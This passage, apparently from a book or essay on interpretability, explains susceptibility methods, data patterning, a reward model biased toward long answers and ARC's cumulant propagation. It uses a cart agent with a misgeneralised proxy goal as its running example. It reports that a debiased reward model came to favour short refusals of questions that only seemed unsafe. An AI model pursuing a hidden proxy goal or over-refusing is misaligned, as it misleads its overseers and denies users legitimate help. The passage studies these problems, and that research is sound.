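The covariance of φ with ΔL is 2.5 for code and −1.25 for legal text, so the susceptibilities are −2.5 and +1.25. A negative value means that changes which damage the head also make code harder to predict. The head therefore probably helps to predict code, which Baker and colleagues call expression. A positive value suggests suppression, meaning that the head makes the text less probable. A second head might respond in the opposite way:

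| | Code | Legal text |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | −2.5 | +1.25 |
| Head B | +2.0 | −1.5 |

Real tables are much larger because the researchers usually calculate a separate value for each word or word fragment in its context. They then use principal component analysis to find the main patterns of variation. In the small table, the main pattern links the contrast between code and legal text to the contrast between heads A and B.

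### Recovering a known circuit

Baker and colleagues tested the method on a transformer with 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads. The model was trained on part of the Pile, a text collection that includes web pages, code, patents and court opinions. They sampled 20,000 words or word fragments from each of their datasets.

The strongest pattern was nearly the same for all heads and mostly separated the beginnings of words from their endings. The second pattern singled out the induction circuit, which continues repeated text. If "the cat" appeared earlier and the model reads "the" again, this circuit raises the probability of "cat". The five heads that earlier work had assigned to the circuit all had one sign in this pattern, and the other 11 had the opposite sign. This result held for four models trained with different seeds. A third pattern partly matched the heads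 that earlier ablations had linked to closing brackets.

The second pattern accounts for only 1.8% of the variance in the first layer and 0.4% in the second. Someone who kept only the strongest pattern would have missed the circuit, much as someone who ranked features by variance would discard the rare one that separates the two carts.

The check against earlier circuit analysis is useful but not fully independent, because some of the same researchers had done that analysis and knew which heads to expect. The two methods also agree more on which heads belong together than on individual words. For single words, susceptibilities correlated very little with the change in loss after ablating a head. Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that susceptibilities add information, but it also means ablation cannot confirm them word by word.

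### Development during training and larger models

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, followed the same transformer through training. They drew each word as a point, placing words close together if the 16 heads responded to them similarly. Early in training, the points formed a thin, poorly sorted body. It thickened later, when the induction circuit formed and repeated sequences separated from other text. The researchers also found a "fin" of spaces and line breaks, arranged by how many spacing characters came before them. Nobody had described this structure before, so the method can reveal patterns researchers were not looking for. The overall shape was similar in all four seeds. Flattening 16 dimensions into a picture can create false patterns, so the researchers also checked the main changes against the average susceptibilities of each type of text.

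*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter language model, and found 510 clusters among 780,000 words in context. The clusters often reflected function more than spelling. An asterisk for multiplication and an asterisk for italics fell into different clusters, while "will", "must" and "should" shared one. About half of the clusters matched a sparse autoencoder feature, although the autoencoders came from a different, 70-million-parameter model. The clusters remained recognizable in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, but a new search in the larger models found only 241 to 358. Baker and colleagues put the cost of analyzing every attention head in a 1.4-billion-parameter model at about $5,000 for one moment in training.

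The sampling may be less reliable at this scale. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, studied how Pythia-1B matches brackets. They found that the standard sampler moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples reflected other networks more than the trained one. When the pull toward the trained weights was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the samples contained almost no information about the loss.

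They therefore measured the loss within a region where predictions stayed the same, and compared it with a bracket circuit they had identified separately by intervening on the model. Across 154 checkpoints, changes in the curvature of the loss for each component correlated with changes in that component's causal effect (median rank correlation 0.51). Much of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, so the curvature was better at showing when the model changed than which component was responsible. The study tested the geometry behind the LLC, not susceptibilities, but both are usually estimated with the same sampler.

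### Choosing data to produce a structure

If a table of susceptibilities predicts how components respond to data, researchers can also use it in reverse. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, write the predicted response as

dμ = χ dh

where dh lists small changes to the data and dμ the resulting changes in the quantities of interest. To get a desired dμ, they calculate

dh = χ⁺ dμ

where χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, which gives the smallest suitable change. In the invented table, suppose engineers want to lower head A's φ by one unit without affecting head B. They would have to add 1.2 units of code and 1.6 units of legal text. Code alone would lower A's value but also raise B's, and the legal text compensates for this.

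Wang and Murfet first used the method to control the induction circuit by changing how much the words associated with it counted in the training loss. The circuit hardly formed when these words had zero weight, and it formed earlier when their weight was doubled or quadrupled. This is not very surprising, since training puts little pressure on a model to learn repetitions that do not affect its loss. Measuring enough susceptibilities for the experiment took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

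Their second experiment is closer to the problem of the carts. It uses the bracket task of Li and colleagues, where counting parentheses and checking their nesting both fit the training data perfectly, so the free energy formula favors the rule with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet measured how 1,024 training strings affected the LLC of models that followed each rule. Strings such as "(())))", which would be properly nested without the last two symbols, raised the LLC of the nesting rule most. Both rules reject these strings, but the theory predicts that adding more of them to the training data will make counting more common.

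They replaced about 18% of the training set with such strings and trained 100 new models. Models trained on the original data had answered 31% of the disputed strings correctly on average, with some following each rule. The new models averaged 0.4%, and all 100 followed the counting rule. A second dataset, meant to favor nesting, raised the average to 49.7%. The researchers had intended it to work by raising the LLC of counting, but the LLC fell for both rules, and fell more for nesting.

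Wang and Murfet thus changed which rule the models learned without showing them any disputed strings. For the carts, this would mean changing the learned goal using only episodes in which the nurse stands beside the lamp. But they needed trained models of both kinds to choose the training strings, and they used the disputed strings to tell the models apart. Engineers who already suspect that the learned goal involves the nurse could more easily move her away from the lamp in some episodes, much as researchers randomized the coin's position in CoinRun. Patterning would be more useful if such episodes were hard to produce.

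*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) objects that susceptibilities are averages over sampled parameters, whereas what matters in practice is how a network responds to further training. The framework does not address whether that response is reproducible. The results from the 100 retrained models partly address this objection, since the share of each rule moved in the predicted direction, but Wang and Murfet did not predict the size of the shift.

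### A reward model that prefers long answers

The closest test on a system with a known proxy used a reward model, a network that scores answers so that developers can train a language model to produce better ones. Reward models often favor long or elaborately formatted answers. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) tried to remove this bias from a reward model with 9 billion parameters, the largest model on which these researchers have measured susceptibilities. It had learned from about 75,000 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better.

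Their benchmark includes easy pairs, in which the better answer is longer or more formatted, and hard pairs, in which the worse answer is longer or more formatted. The researchers measured how each training pair affected the loss on the easy and hard pairs. They then reweighted the training pairs, with weights intended to reduce the loss on hard pairs and increase it on easy ones, and retrained the model with five seeds.

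| Benchmark pairs | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| All topics, easy | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| All topics, hard | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| Chat, easy | 90.5% | 65.5% |
| Chat, hard | 29.9% | 65.9% |
| Code, easy | 73.0% | 73.2% |
| Code, hard | 29.1% | 29.4% |

In chat, the gap between easy and hard pairs disappeared, which suggests that style no longer had much net effect on the scores. Nothing changed in code, and overall accuracy stayed about the same, at 66.4% compared with 66.9%. Wang and colleagues used the new weights to train models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, without measuring susceptibilities again, and the bias fell in those models too.

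As a serious side effect, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% on easy pairs where the right response was to answer a question that only seemed unsafe. The researchers traced this to a small group of training pairs in which the worse response was a short refusal, and confirmed the cause with a further experiment. An advantage of the method is that it lets researchers trace a failure to particular examples. The main improvement is harder to judge because the researchers used the same benchmark to define the target, guide the choice of settings and measure the result. On a second benchmark, which they had also consulted when choosing settings, accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

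This experiment also did not locate the bias inside the network. Its table relates training pairs to benchmark losses and does not include attention heads, so the researchers had to know how the bias appeared in behavior. A reward model only scores answers, but its preference for length would become a learned goal if a language model trained on its scores consistently steered toward long answers.

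None of these studies used susceptibilities on an agent with a known proxy goal. Wang and Murfet discuss the agent that went to the corner instead of the cheese. They suggest going to the corner may be the simpler policy and that better-chosen data could make it less favorable, but they call such applications "prospective".

### Which response belongs to the goal

To try the method on a cart, engineers could compare how its components respond to more episodes with lamps and to more episodes with nurses. Episodes from the original training data would make the two columns of the table identical, so the engineers would have to add episodes from wards where the lamp and the nurse are apart. The formula allows this because the probe data can differ from the training data, but someone must again think to test for the nurse first.

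A component that responded strongly to nurses might only help the cart avoid them. The engineers could look for components that respond differently depending on whether the rewarded route leads to the lamp or the nurse, then test them by editing them. Susceptibilities could shorten the list of components to test, but they do not define what a goal is.

### Calculating average outputs from the weights

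The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has combined statistics and mechanism in a different way. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) uses the weights of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network of fully connected layers, to estimate its average output over a specified distribution of inputs. The usual method is to run the network on many random inputs and average the results.

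A single ReLU unit, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, shows why this can save work. If its input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, its average output is

1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399

The output has a standard deviation of about 0.58. Because sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, a standard error of 0.001 would require about 340,000 samples.

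In a deep network, the inputs to later layers no longer follow an exact bell curve. The paper's method, cumulant propagation, tracks how each layer's weights change the distribution. Cumulants are statistics that summarize a distribution, starting with its mean, its variance and a measure of its asymmetry. In a wide layer the higher cumulants are small, like the interaction terms in field theories of wide networks, so a few cumulants can describe the layer well. For wide MLPs with random weights, the method estimated the expected loss more efficiently than random sampling.

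These networks have not learned anything, so the result is not a test on a known proxy goal. Training also creates dependencies among weights that a calculation for random weights can ignore. The paper makes what it calls a bold conjecture that reasoning from a network's mechanisms can match any other method of estimation, provided researchers also know how training selected the parameters. If so, researchers could accurately estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play.

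If it held for trained agents, engineers could estimate how often a cart would go to the nurse on wards where she stands away from the lamp. They could run the cart in simulation for common situations, so the calculation would be most valuable for rare failures. They would have to simulate about a million wards to see a failure that occurs on one in a million. To use the calculation, they would still have to specify which wards to average over and which behavior to count.
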